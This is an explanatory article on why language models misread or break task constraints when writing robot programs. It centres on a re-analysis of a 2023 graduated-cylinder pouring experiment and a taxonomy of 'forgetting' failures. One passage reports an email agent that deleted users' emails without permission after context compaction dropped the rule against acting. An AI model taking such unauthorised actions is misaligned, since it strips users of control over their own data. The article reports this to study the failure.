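# Why language models forget or misread task constraints when writing robot programs and other domain-specific code

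## What a robot-programming prompt contains and what the model does with it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write programs for robots. A person sends the model a prompt describing a job in ordinary language, the model returns code (usually Python), and the robot runs it. Besides the request, the prompt must also contain prompt-supplied facts, such as the height of a beaker on the bench, and task constraints, which are rules the code must obey, such as "use only these functions". Models often break these rules or invent a number when the prompt gave the real one. In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) called the models "forgetful" after three of them made such mistakes while programming a robot arm to pour from one container into another.

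The word "forget" is a little misleading, because the whole prompt normally stays available to the model until it writes the last line of code. The model misses constraints because of how it uses the prompt.

### Writing code one token at a time

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word; in code it may be a bracket or a few digits. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, so each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) describes this left-to-right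 procedure as the predominant one and studies an alternative, diffusion models, which can fill in many tokens at once.

If the model writes a wrong height near the top of a program, it predicts every later line from text that includes that height, so those lines will probably be consistent with the error. The model can write a correction further down, but no step in the generation procedure makes it go back and check.

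The operation that lets a new token draw on earlier text is attention. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, a vector, and attention mixes information from earlier vectors into the current one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give the calculation for token $i$ as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

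The model computes a query $q_i$ from the current token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from that token and each one before it. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the more of that token's value goes into the sum. Scaling by $d_k$, the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a token that gets more weight leaves less for the others. The model repeats this in several "heads" side by side in each of a dozen to a hundred or so layers, so no single number measures how much attention a given rule received.

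The sum stops at $j = i$, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In a robot prompt, the list of object sizes usually comes near the beginning and the request at the end. When the model processes the entry for a particular beaker, it therefore cannot yet take into account that the robot will need that beaker. It has to make that connection later, while processing the request or writing the code, by attending back to the right entry among many similar ones.

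### What the model learned and what the prompt supplies

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. The model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and later stages train it to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others. Prompting does not change the weights, and Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

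If the prompt contains nothing on some point, the model writes what its training makes likely, which is its learned default. If the prompt does settle the point, that text changes the probabilities, usually in the right direction, but the learned default is still in the weights and still affects them. Training in instruction-following makes the model more likely to write code that follows the prompt, but nothing in the generation procedure enforces the prompt's instructions.

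The model's learned defaults are mostly helpful in everyday programming, because its training data includes thousands of programs that sort a list or read a file. They are less useful for robot code, and the way people have set up robot programming makes them less useful still.

### Code as the robot's policy

The now common approach goes back to *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a Google project that the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits with giving the idea its clear form. In robotics, a policy decides the robot's next action from its sensor data. *Code as Policies* uses Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to write the policy as a short Python program. The program calls ready-made perception functions, which find objects in a camera image, and control functions, which move the robot. If the instruction is to move right until the robot sees an apple,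 the program is a two-line loop. The first line calls `detect_object` to look for the apple, and while none is in view, the second calls `set_velocity` to keep the robot moving sideways at a speed of 0.1.

The model writes the loop and chooses the numbers. Engineers wrote `detect_object` and `set_velocity` beforehand. The prompt consisted of hints, such as import lines that name the available functions, and examples in which a command is followed by the code that carries it out. Liang and colleagues report that the model could also use functions that appear nowhere in its training data, provided they had meaningful names and appeared in the prompt.

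Liang and colleagues also wanted the model to fill gaps. When asked to do the movement again "but faster" and to the left, Codex changed the speed from 0.1 to 0.2 and reversed the sign, without being told what "faster" meant in metres per second. When the generated code called a function that did not exist, the system asked the model to write that function as well. These inventions were useful because the prompt had left the details open. When a prompt gives the number and restricts the model to a fixed list of functions, the same behaviour is a fault. Much of what people call forgetting looks like the model inventing details that the prompt had already specified.

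Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Robotics*, turned the approach into a procedure for conversational models. Engineers define a small library of high-level functions with descriptive names and link each one to the robot's underlying systems, so a call to `move_to(x, y, z)` may run a full motion planner. The prompt lists the functions and describes the task. A person then reads the model's code or tests it in simulation, and reports faults in the chat before the code runs on the robot.

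Vemprala and colleagues' example of a household robot making an omelette shows how much the program depends on the function descriptions. When the prompt only named functions such as `cook_item()`, ChatGPT called `cook_item(PAN_LOCATION, COOKING_TIME)` without giving either parameter a value. Adding a one-sentence explanation of each function made the program much more sensible. However, the prompt ambiguously described `go_to_location(object_name)` as moving the robot to a set of coordinates, and the code passed coordinates in six calls and an object name in the other two. The paper presents this as an example of good prompting, and it is, but the code would still need correcting.

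### Why this kind of code leans on the prompt

A robot's function library is typically private to one laboratory or company, so the model has seen few or no programs that use it. The same is true of other in-house software. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far a good prompt makes up for the missing training. They built test problems on two recent Python libraries and chose models whose training data was unlikely to include the relevant versions. They then compared prompts that contained only the problem with prompts that also contained the full specification of every library function the solution needed.

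The specifications helped only modestly. On the problems for the library numba-cuda, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 8.13% to 13.10% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 35.88% to 44.22% for the much larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, and from 29.95% to 39.04% for DeepSeek-V3. The scores without documentation are above zero partly because a model can sometimes solve a problem without the library. These are older models, and current ones would surely score higher, but the kind of mistake carries over. For example, one specification required at least one input to be in the library's own array format and supplied the function that converts to it, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B skipped the conversion and got a type error. *Learning from Execution* (2026) also found that models misused documented functions or made up undocumented ones, even when the prompt contained all the required documents.

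Training cannot teach a model the values specific to a task, such as which beaker is on a certain bench this morning or where it is. The model can learn what beakers are usually like, and this can easily lead it to produce plausible but wrong numbers.

### The parts of the prompt

Chen and Huang based their prompt on the recommendations of Vemprala and colleagues and printed its text, which makes it a convenient example. The robot was a UR5, a jointed arm with a gripper for holding objects. Software located the glassware from webcam images of printed patterns called markers. The program communicated with the arm through ROS (Robot Operating System), widely used software for passing messages between a robot's components.

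| Part | What it carries | From the pouring prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The model's role, the rules, the surroundings | Use no functions beyond those defined; a 500 mL beaker has a radius of 5.5 cm and a height of 12 cm |
| Function descriptions | What each function takes and does | `get_marker_location(marker_number)` gives a marker's position in metres and its orientation in degrees |
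| Worked example | A sample task with its solution code | Pour from a 100 mL cylinder into a 1 L beaker, with `cylinder_height = 0.255` |
| Objective prompt | The task to do now | Pour from the 25 mL cylinder at Marker 15 into the 500 mL beaker at Marker 7, then put the cylinder back |

To set the cylinder's height correctly, the model has to write `cylinder_height = 0.155`, which requires information from several parts of the prompt. The cylinder's name is in the objective prompt. Its height is in the system prompt, listed as 15.5 cm among about ten similar items. The function descriptions specify metres, so the model has to convert. The worked example, which comes between the list and the request, has a line in exactly the right form but gives the height of a different cylinder, so a model that copies the line unchanged will get the height wrong.

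Jurafsky and Martin note that examples in a prompt seem to help mostly by showing the task and the format of the answer, and that even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Examples are a poor way to convey rules, however. *How to Prompt Your Robot*, a guide to writing robot-programming prompts, describes a robot that must not exceed 1 metre per second. The limit applies to the total speed, which is $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$ for a robot moving on a floor, so a command with $v_x = v_y = 0.8$ breaks it (the total is about 1.13) even though each component is under 1. A model would need to see many examples to infer this rule, which can be stated in one sentence. The guide therefore recommends keeping the examples but also writing out the constraints and explicit guidelines for the code.

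Chen and Huang's example calls a function, `get_object_location`, that the function descriptions do not list, although the prompt forbids unlisted functions. The example also labels the 1 L beaker as a 500 mL one. A model imitating the example would be copying a small breach of the rules, but it is impossible to tell whether these errors affected any of the programs.

### Code that runs and code that does the task

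An interpretation error is a fault that stops the code from running. For example, if a program calls an undefined function, Python stops and prints an error message that names the function. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists typical examples from robot code, such as a variable `ball_position` that no line defines, or an `approach_distance` passed to a picking function that does not accept one.

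An execution error is a fault in code that runs but makes the robot fail. Python checks that a height is a number it can calculate with, but it can't check that number against the glass on the bench. If the height is wrong, the planning software works out the arm's path around a cylinder of the wrong size. Chen and Huang point out that errors of this sort show up only when someone sees the bad outcome. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025) reports the same silent failures in model-written code for small embedded devices, where some of the code compiled and then broke a later stage of the process.

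The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) attributes the gap to a mismatch between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and the robot's world, which is continuous and partly random. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a robot stacked cubes imprecisely because of a one-character error, a wrong sign on one coordinate in the formula that converts camera pixels into positions. The formula was still valid code and returned a position every time.

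For this reason, *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of robot-programming models, measures how often the generated code runs separately from how often the robot completes the task. In one example, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a program that was supposed to stack a red cube on a green one. The program looks up the position of both cubes, calculates a point 5 cm above the green one, moves the gripper there and opens it. Every function it calls exists, but the program never picks up the red cube.

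## The 2023 pouring experiment, before and after prompt enrichment

In their pouring experiment, Chen and Huang asked three models for thirty programs in all. None completed the task, although by Chen and Huang's own error labels, twenty-five contained no errors that would stop Python. They then enriched the prompt by adding material aimed at the errors they had just seen and asked for thirty more programs, more than half of which worked.

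The experiment dates from October 2023 and doesn't show what current models can do. It matters because people began describing models as "forgetful" in robot programming after it, and because the prompt, sample errors and the result of every trial were published. Some of those details complicate the explanation that the models forgot.

### One task, three models

The robot had to move to a neutral home position, reach for a 25 mL graduated cylinder, grasp it at its midpoint, pour its contents into a 500 mL beaker and put it back. Chen and Huang describe this as a common step in biochemical lab tests, which they would like robots to take over.

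A motion planner called MoveIt plans the arm's path in a virtual copy of the workspace, which the program has to fill with objects. For each piece of glassware, the program calls `add_cylinder_to_workspace` with a name, position, height and radius. The position comes from the camera, but the height and radius can only come from the prompt.

The models were GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613), which ran ChatGPT; Google's chatbot Bard; and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Each got the same prompt ten times, because the models pick tokens partly at random and can write a different program each time. Nobody could fully repeat the experiment now, because OpenAI scheduled that version of GPT-3.5 to shut down in September 2024, and *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced the end of the Bard name in February of that year.

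### Six kinds of error

Chen and Huang went through the programs by hand and sorted the faults into four interpretation errors and two execution errors.

| Error | Kind | What is wrong with the code | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Interpretation | It uses a variable or function that nothing has defined yet | A call to `move_and_place_object`, which does not exist |
| Syntax | Interpretation | It breaks Python's grammar | An unclosed parenthesis |
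| Import | Interpretation | It leaves out a library it needs | No line that imports `rospy` or `FunctionLib` |
| ROS | Interpretation | It misuses ROS or never connects to it | No call to `rospy.init_node('gpt')` |
| Factual | Execution | It has an invented value in place of a prompt-supplied fact | A height of 6.5 cm for a cylinder 15.5 cm tall |
| Physical | Execution | It orders an action that cannot work or spoils the task | Opening the gripper over the beaker |

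Every function in the passage is on the permitted list, but the sequence contains a physical error. The program calls `pour`, which moves the arm to the beaker and tips the cylinder. The next lines move the gripper to a point 10 cm above the beaker, lower it and open it, which releases the cylinder there. The arm then returns to the cylinder's starting place with an empty gripper and opens the gripper again. A comment beside the lowering step reads "Move down to pour the contents into the beaker", although the pouring is already over. In effect, the program pours twice, once with the ready-made function and once with its own sequence of steps.

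The classification covers more than the experiment. No program in either round got a syntax label, and the undefined function in the name-error example places a 100 mL beaker, which the pouring task does not involve. At least some of the examples probably come from other requests.

A more important problem is that Chen and Huang attribute only the execution errors to forgetfulness, although several of the interpretation errors also violate explicit instructions. The system prompt requires the model always to import `FunctionLib` and bans functions outside the list. The function descriptions add that every program must initialise a ROS node, and the worked example includes the lines that do this. A program that omits those lines violates the prompt as clearly as one that uses a wrong height, but the omission makes Python stop with an error message. Calling a made-up function also breaks a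 rule, though an undefined variable may be an ordinary slip.

### Thirty programs, no successes

In Experiment 1, which used the original prompt, 29 of the 30 programs had a factual error and 28 had a physical one. GPT-3.5 made factual errors in all ten of its programs and physical errors in nine. Bard made both kinds in all ten, and LLaMA-2 made each kind in nine. Interpretation errors were much rarer. Four GPT-3.5 programs lacked both the imports and the ROS start-up, and one LLaMA-2 program used an undefined name. Bard's programs had no interpretation errors, although all ten failed.

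The labels record only whether a kind of error occurs in a program, so a program with one wrong radius counts the same as a program with four wrong sizes. Deciding whether a movement is "unnecessary" also takes judgment, and Chen and Huang report no check by a second person. But the rates are so close to 100% that a few disputed labels would change little.

### The invented dimensions

The example of a factual error is four lines long, and the correct values are all in the prompt.

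| Quantity | In the prompt | In the program | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height of 25 mL cylinder | 15.5 cm | 0.065 m | 9 cm too short |
| Radius of 25 mL cylinder | 2.5 cm | 0.0125 m | Half the right value |
| Height of 500 mL beaker | 12 cm | 0.25 m | 13 cm too tall |
| Radius of 500 mL beaker | 5.5 cm | 0.065 m | 1 cm too wide |

If the rest of this program follows the worked example, it places the centre of each object half its height above the marker. The virtual cylinder then ends 6.5 cm above the marker, and the planner's model of the bench omits the top 9 cm of the real one. A path that clears the virtual cylinder can still hit the glass. A program that calculates the midpoint from the same height will also try to grasp the cylinder 4.5 cm too low. The virtual beaker is too tall, so the planner keeps the arm out of 13 cm of empty air above the real rim.

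Chen and Huang call all four numbers fabricated, but the model more likely copied the beaker's radius, 0.065, from the wrong place in the prompt. That is the radius of the 1 L beaker, given as 6.5 cm in the list and as `beaker_radius = 0.065` in the worked example. The example mistakenly registers the 1 L beaker under the name `beaker_500mL`, so a model that takes the radius for `beaker_500mL` from the example will write 0.065. The same number also appears as the cylinder's height, which may be a coincidence.

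The cylinder's radius is exactly half the listed one, so the model may have treated 2.5 cm as a diameter. Alternatively, the model's learned default for a 25 mL cylinder may have been more realistic than the entry in the prompt, and therefore hard for the entry to displace. A cylinder with the listed dimensions has a volume of $\pi \times 2.5^2 \times 15.5 \approx 304$ cubic centimetres, or about 300 mL, which is far too big for a 25 mL cylinder. The listed radius may be that of the foot, or include some clearance for the gripper. The invented dimensions give about 32 mL, which is close to the nominal capacity. The invented beaker does not support this explanation, as it would hold more than three litres.

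One printed example is not enough to tell where the numbers came from, and it isn't clear which of the three models wrote it. The model may have made the numbers up, but there are at least two other possible explanations, which would call for different fixes.

### Faults in the prompt itself

Besides the mislabelled beaker, the unlisted `get_object_location` and the mixture of centimetres and metres, the prompt is inconsistent about the arguments of `close_gripper`. The function's description lists the object's name and width, but the heading above it, `close_gripper(name)`, includes only the name, so a model that follows the heading leaves out the width.

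The most serious fault appears in only one of the two printed versions of the paper. The symposium version shows the lines of the worked example that Chen and Huang later replaced. Those lines give the 100 mL cylinder a height of 0.245 m and a radius of 0.02 m, whereas the list in the prompt gives 25.5 cm and 3.25 cm. In the appendix to the other version, the example has 0.255 m and 0.0325 m, which match the list. It is unclear which lines the models received in Experiment 1. If they received the older ones, the example showed them code that ignores the list in the same place where they went on to ignore it.

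The 29 factual errors in 30 programs could come from a general weakness in language models or from a fault in the prompt. Either could explain why the results were so uniform across three quite different models. All 30 programs came from the same prompt, and repeating it cannot show which explanation is correct.

Other evidence suggests that the prompt was not the only cause. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) sorts the errors in programs for robots that move around and fetch things. Sending the robot to a place that did not exist or having it pick up an invalid object accounted for 33.7% of the execution errors for GPT-3.5 and 67.7% for PaLM 2, a Google model of the same period. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often programs failed in this way, and inventing a room is a different error from inventing a radius. Still,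 GPT-3.5 could evidently invent parts of the robot's surroundings even without a mislabelled beaker in the prompt.

### What changed in Experiment 2

In the second round, Chen and Huang kept the task, models and number of trials the same and changed three parts of the prompt.

The researchers added a function, `get_object_dimensions`, to the function descriptions. It takes the name of an object and returns its radius and height from the list in the system prompt. The model now only has to write the name correctly, and the function looks up the numbers. It presumably returns them in metres, so the model would not have to convert the units.

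They rewrote the worked example to use the new function. They replaced lines such as `beaker_radius = 0.065` with code that calls `get_object_dimensions("beaker 1L")` and takes the radius and height from the result.

The third change added two sentences to the objective prompt. One reads "Don't move to above the beaker before pouring, just call the pour function." The other tells the model to put the object back on the table after pouring and only then open the gripper. These instructions rule out the double pouring and the dropped cylinder in the physical error example.

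Chen and Huang describe the added sentence about the `pour` function as reinforcing a constraint. This is generous, since the original prompt has no rule against moving above the beaker for the models to forget. The prompt only describes `pour` as making the robot go near the target container and rotate its wrist. A reader can infer from this that a separate movement is unnecessary. The models failed to draw that conclusion, and the added sentence supplied it.

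### Results

The trial-by-trial tables give the following counts, with Experiment 1 before the arrow and Experiment 2 after it.

| Programs out of 10 | GPT-3.5 | Bard | LLaMA-2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task completed | 0 → 6 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 4 |
| Factual error | 10 → 1 | 10 → 1 | 9 → 0 |
| Physical error | 9 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 9 → 3 |
| Name error | 0 → 3 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 6 |
| Import error | 4 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
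| ROS error | 4 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

In their text Chen and Huang give completion rates of 60% for GPT-3.5, 70% for Bard and 40% for LLaMA-2, and say that execution errors fell by 94.7%, 95% and 83.3%. The error figures follow from the table if one adds the factual and physical labels for each model and compares the two rounds:

$$1 - \frac{1+0}{10+9} = 94.7\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{1+0}{10+10} = 95\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{0+3}{9+9} = 83.3\%.$$

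Bard's reported completion rate of 70% conflicts with the table, which marks eight of its ten trials as completed. The slides for Chen and Huang's talk repeat the 70% and differ from the table in other ways. They report import and ROS errors in 40% of GPT-3.5's second-round programs, while the table shows them in two of ten. They report none for Bard, while the table shows one of each. The 40% may be a copying mistake, since it is identical to the first-round figure. The slides also list one factual error and one name error for Bard, which can account for at most two failures in ten. A 70% rate would need a third failure without a labelled error, for instance in the motion planning, which Chen and Huang leave out of their classification. Eight completed trials is therefore the better-supported number. These discrepancies do not affect the fall in execution errors, on which the sources agree.

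### New faults in place of old ones

The percentages above leave out interpretation errors. One kind, name errors, where a program uses something undefined, rose from 1 program in 30 to 10. The increase was largest for LLaMA-2, which had six such programs after enrichment, while GPT-3.5 went from none to three. Chen and Huang do not discuss the rise. Across all six types of error, the totals fell by 70% for GPT-3.5, 80% for Bard and 53% for LLaMA-2. These are still large improvements, but LLaMA-2's especially is well short of the published figure.

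Name errors explain most of the remaining failures. All twelve programs that failed in Experiment 2 contained an interpretation error, and in ten of them it was a name error. In seven of the twelve, interpretation errors were the only labelled errors. If the enrichment had removed every factual and physical error from Experiment 1 and changed nothing else, 25 programs would have had no labelled errors, instead of the actual 18.

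The new material may have caused some of these errors. In Chen and Huang's rewritten example, the lines that store a beaker's radius and height run only if the new function finds the beaker. If it doesn't, perhaps because the beaker's name is slightly misspelt, those variables are never defined, and the next line that uses one stops the program with a name error. The example's variable names, such as `beaker_1L_radius`, also include the size of the glassware, so the model has to change `1L` to `500mL` everywhere, and any name it misses will be undefined. Both explanations are guesses, because there is no record of which names were undefined.

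The exchange was probably a good one in practice, because a program with an undefined name stops with an error message, whereas one with a wrong height moves a real arm towards glass. Missing imports and ROS start-up lines are also easy to add automatically, and Chen and Huang recommend using scripts to check for these errors. A script like that would not have been enough to fix any of the thirty programs in Experiment 1, because all of them also had execution errors.

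### What ten trials can show

Ten trials per model are few, but a change from no successes to six is large. Suppose that the new prompt had made no difference to GPT-3.5. Its six successes would then have fallen at random among twenty programs, ten from each prompt. The probability that all six fell among the ten from the new prompt is

$$\binom{10}{6} \Big/ \binom{20}{6} = \frac{210}{38{,}760} \approx 0.0054.$$

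Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. For LLaMA-2, with four successes, p is about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For Bard, it is about 0.0007 with eight successes and 0.003 with seven. Chen and Huang report no significance tests.

The fall in factual errors is harder to attribute to chance than the rise in completions. The number of LLaMA-2 programs with factual errors dropped from nine to none (p ≈ 0.0001). The rise in name errors also looks real in the three models combined (p ≈ 0.006), although it is not conclusive for any one of them.

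It is much more certain that the models improved than by how much. Six successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The results also can't be used to rank the models, since even the difference between Bard's eight successes and LLaMA-2's four has a p-value of about 0.17.

These calculations account only for the randomness in what a model writes when it gets the same prompt again. They don't cover other tasks, other laboratories' function libraries or another wording of the same request. Chen and Huang acknowledge that they tested a single task. They also wrote the new sentences after seeing how the programs failed, then tested them on the request that had produced the failures, so the gain would probably be smaller on a task that nobody had debugged beforehand. Bard's results are also less certain because the paper doesn't give its version,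 and Google could have updated the service between the two rounds.

### Which change did the work

In the slides for their talk, Chen and Huang present the new function as the remedy for factual errors and the specific sentences as the remedy for physical ones. The totals fit this well, since factual errors fell from 29 programs to 2 and physical errors from 28 to 3. But every prompt in Experiment 2 included all the changes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

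For instance, the rewritten worked example no longer contains hard-coded sizes. If models had been copying numbers from it, removing them would have reduced factual errors even without a new function. The sentences in the objective prompt could also have had side effects. A program that calls `pour` is shorter than one that builds its own pouring movement, and has fewer places where errors can occur.

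The improvement in completion rates is even harder to divide between the two changes, because almost every program in Experiment 1 had both kinds of execution error. If Chen and Huang had repaired only the factual errors, a single program in thirty, written by LLaMA-2, would have been free of errors. Repairing only the physical errors would have fixed none. A test of either change alone might therefore have found hardly any improvement in completion, even if the change worked exactly as intended. Separating their effects would require running four prompts (neither change, each one alone, and both) and counting the errors of each kind as well as the successes. Later work has better evidence on why looking a number up in a function should be safer than copying it.

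### The sentence that did not help

Chen and Huang also tried general emphasis, without singling out any fact or rule. They told the models that all the information provided "should be treated as factual information and shouldn't be ignored". They report that unsatisfactory results persisted, and conclude that simple reinforcement is ineffective.

This finding has the least support of any in the paper. The paper gives no trial counts or error labels for it, and it's not clear which models got the sentence or where in the prompt it appeared. "Unsatisfactory" could mean that nothing changed, or that, say, factual errors fell from ten programs to seven but the task still failed. Nearly every program had physical errors, so a sentence about factual information could hardly have raised the completion rate. The observation is plausible and comes from people who had worked with the prompt for some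 time, but the paper gives numbers only for the two specific sentences it is compared with.

The same goes for advice they draw from the work, that "Place the cylinder back to its original position" gives more accurate results than "Put it back". The first round's request to put the cylinder "back to where it was" was already fairly explicit, but no program carried out the task.

### What came of the method

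*Alchemist* (Karli, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 system into which the group built its remedies, intended for people with little programming experience. The software automatically added text to each request. If a request contained the word "pour", it appended the two sentences from Experiment 2 almost unchanged. It also began every request with "By using the function library you are provided", to discourage calls to invented functions. A script corrected missing imports and ROS start-up lines. The group had tried other remedies for execution errors, such as putting more rules into the initial prompt. They found that adding text to each request worked best, but give no figures for that comparison.

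Ten people tried the system on a mock laboratory task with beads in place of chemicals. Five worked in biology, chemistry or biophysics and five in robotics. Eight encountered at least one error in the generated code, for a total of 18 errors. Three people encountered factual errors and one encountered a physical error. Five encountered name errors, despite the phrase added to prevent some of them. Karli and colleagues say that errors became less frequent but did not disappear. But nobody used a version without the added text, so the study can't show how much the text reduced errors.

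Newer models do far better at this sort of work. *User-on-the-Loop for Human-Robot Interaction* (Della Corte, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with a similar arrangement of arm, markers and motion planner. The nine tasks included sorting objects, stacking them and handing them to a person. The models wrote Python-like plans out of high-level functions such as `pick_object`, and a user could correct each plan up to three times. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each failed one task and GPT-5 failed none. With one or two examples, none of the models failed a task.

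Della Corte acted as the user and knew the system better than an ordinary user would. The comparison with 2023 is also loose on factual errors, because the object sizes were in a catalogue file outside the prompt, so the models had no height or radius to copy wrongly.

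## What "forgetting" a constraint can mean

When a program gives a cylinder the wrong height, the code looks much the same whatever caused the mistake. At least five different failures can produce it:

- **Lost:** the fact or rule was no longer in the context when the model wrote the code.
- **Unused:** it was in the context but made no difference to the code.
- **Overridden:** it made some difference, but the model's learned default was stronger.
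- **Misread:** the model used it but got the meaning wrong, because the wording, units or worked example were ambiguous or contradictory.
- **Not carried out:** the model understood the rule and stated it correctly, then wrote code that breaks it.

People call all five "forgetting", but only the first resembles forgetting in the ordinary sense. The difference matters for repairs because repeating a rule restores it if it was lost from the context, but doesn't clarify it if it was ambiguous.

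### A robot case of each

Suppose an engineer starts a long session with a robot arm by writing "don't open the gripper until I confirm". Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long sessions many systems use compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary written by a model. If the summary records the task and the positions of the beakers but omits the engineer's instruction, the model no longer has the rule and may write a program that opens the gripper without confirmation.

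Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, produced this failure with an email agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 compaction summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries dropped the rule (37%). Restating the rule after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the rule was a major cause but not the only one.

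Compaction seems especially likely to drop this kind of rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build.

A model can fail to use a fact that is still in its context. The prompt lists the cylinder's height as 15.5 cm, but the program sets `cylinder_height = 0.2`, as it would have if the prompt had omitted the height. Long contexts make this more likely. *Slipstream* (2026) uses the term "context rot" for the fall in accuracy as a context grows, even when everything relevant is still there.

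The axis convention in Chen and Huang's prompt is an example of a rule that can be overridden. It defines right as the positive y direction, whereas in ROS positive y usually points left. A model asked to move the gripper 10 cm to the right may subtract 0.1 from y, as most ROS code would, and the arm will go left. The difference between an overridden rule and an unused one is a matter of degree. An overridden rule still makes the correct code somewhat more likely, so some programs should have the correct sign if the model writes enough of them.

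Misreading needs a prompt that permits more than one reading. "Stop 10 cm above the beaker" could mean above the rim or above the marker on the bench. For a beaker 12 cm tall, the first reading puts the gripper 22 cm above the bench, and the second drives it into the glass. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define this kind of ambiguity by its effect on the program. A requirement $R$ is ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations, $I$ and $I'$, that give different outputs for at least one input $x$:

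$$\exists\, I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R),\ \exists\, x:\quad F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(R)$ is the set of plausible interpretations and $F_I$ is what the program should do under interpretation $I$. By this definition, vague wording is harmless if every plausible interpretation leads to the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues give the example of a list "filtered by" a threshold, where one program keeps the items above the threshold and another keeps the rest. They point out that earlier studies of code generation could not separate a model's mistakes from the effects of an unclear request.

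Finally, a program might begin with the comment "total speed must not exceed 1 m/s" and then set both horizontal components to 0.8, which breaks the limit. The model evidently had the rule available and could state it, but the code does not follow it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem but doesn't follow it when asked to solve the problem itself. For code generation, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) reports limited evidence of a gap between stating a rule and obeying it.

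This last failure is more plausible for rules that require some reasoning than for plain numbers. A model that has just written that the cylinder is 0.155 m tall only has to copy the number into the next line.

### The argument that models forget

Chen and Huang write that the models "appear to 'forget'" information in the prompt or do not treat it as factual. These are two different claims. The first could describe a fact that was lost or unused, and the second sounds more like a fact that a learned default overrode. Their case for either one can be set out as follows:

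1. The fact was in the prompt.
2. The code contradicts it.
3. No other explanation fits.
4. Therefore the model forgot the fact or did not treat it as one.

The first premise is true of the object sizes, which the prompt listed. It is doubtful for many of the physical errors, since the original prompt contained no rule against moving above the beaker before pouring.

The second premise is also mostly true, since 29 of the 30 first-round programs had factual errors. But the beaker radius in the printed program matches the mislabelled worked example, so that value contradicts one part of the prompt and agrees with another.

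The third premise is the weak one, because some of the wrong sizes could come from misreading the prompt and others from a learned default. Chen and Huang don't report asking the models to state the sizes, or changing a size to see whether the code changed, so their data can't rule out either explanation.

The success of the enriched prompt doesn't show that their explanation is right, even though the remedies were designed for models that forget. The function that looks up an object's size should help whether the model would otherwise have skipped the list, defaulted to a familiar value, confused the units or copied from the example.

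Chen and Huang told the model to treat all the information as factual, and it didn't work, but that failure doesn't settle the matter either. If the prompt gives two radii for something called a 500 mL beaker, telling the model to believe everything in the prompt doesn't help it choose between them.

So "forgetful" reasonably describes how the programs looked, but the 2023 data do not establish what went wrong inside the models. Forgetting could still explain the errors in many of the 29 programs.

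### Tests that tell the failures apart

An engineer with access to the model could run four tests that take fairly little effort. The table shows the result to expect if a single failure is responsible.

| Failure | Ask the model to recite the fact | Change the value in the prompt | Rename the objects | Remove the contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost | Wrong or no answer | Code stays the same | Still wrong | Still wrong |
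| Unused | Correct | Code stays the same | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| Overridden | Correct | Code seldom changes | Mostly right | Still wrong |
| Misread | Correct number, perhaps with the wrong meaning | Code changes but is still wrong, or follows the conflicting text | Still wrong | Mostly right |
| Not carried out | Correct | The stated value changes, but the code may not match it | Still wrong | Still wrong |

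Real results will be harder to interpret, because several failures can occur together and the same prompt can produce a different program each time. Each version of the prompt therefore needs many runs.

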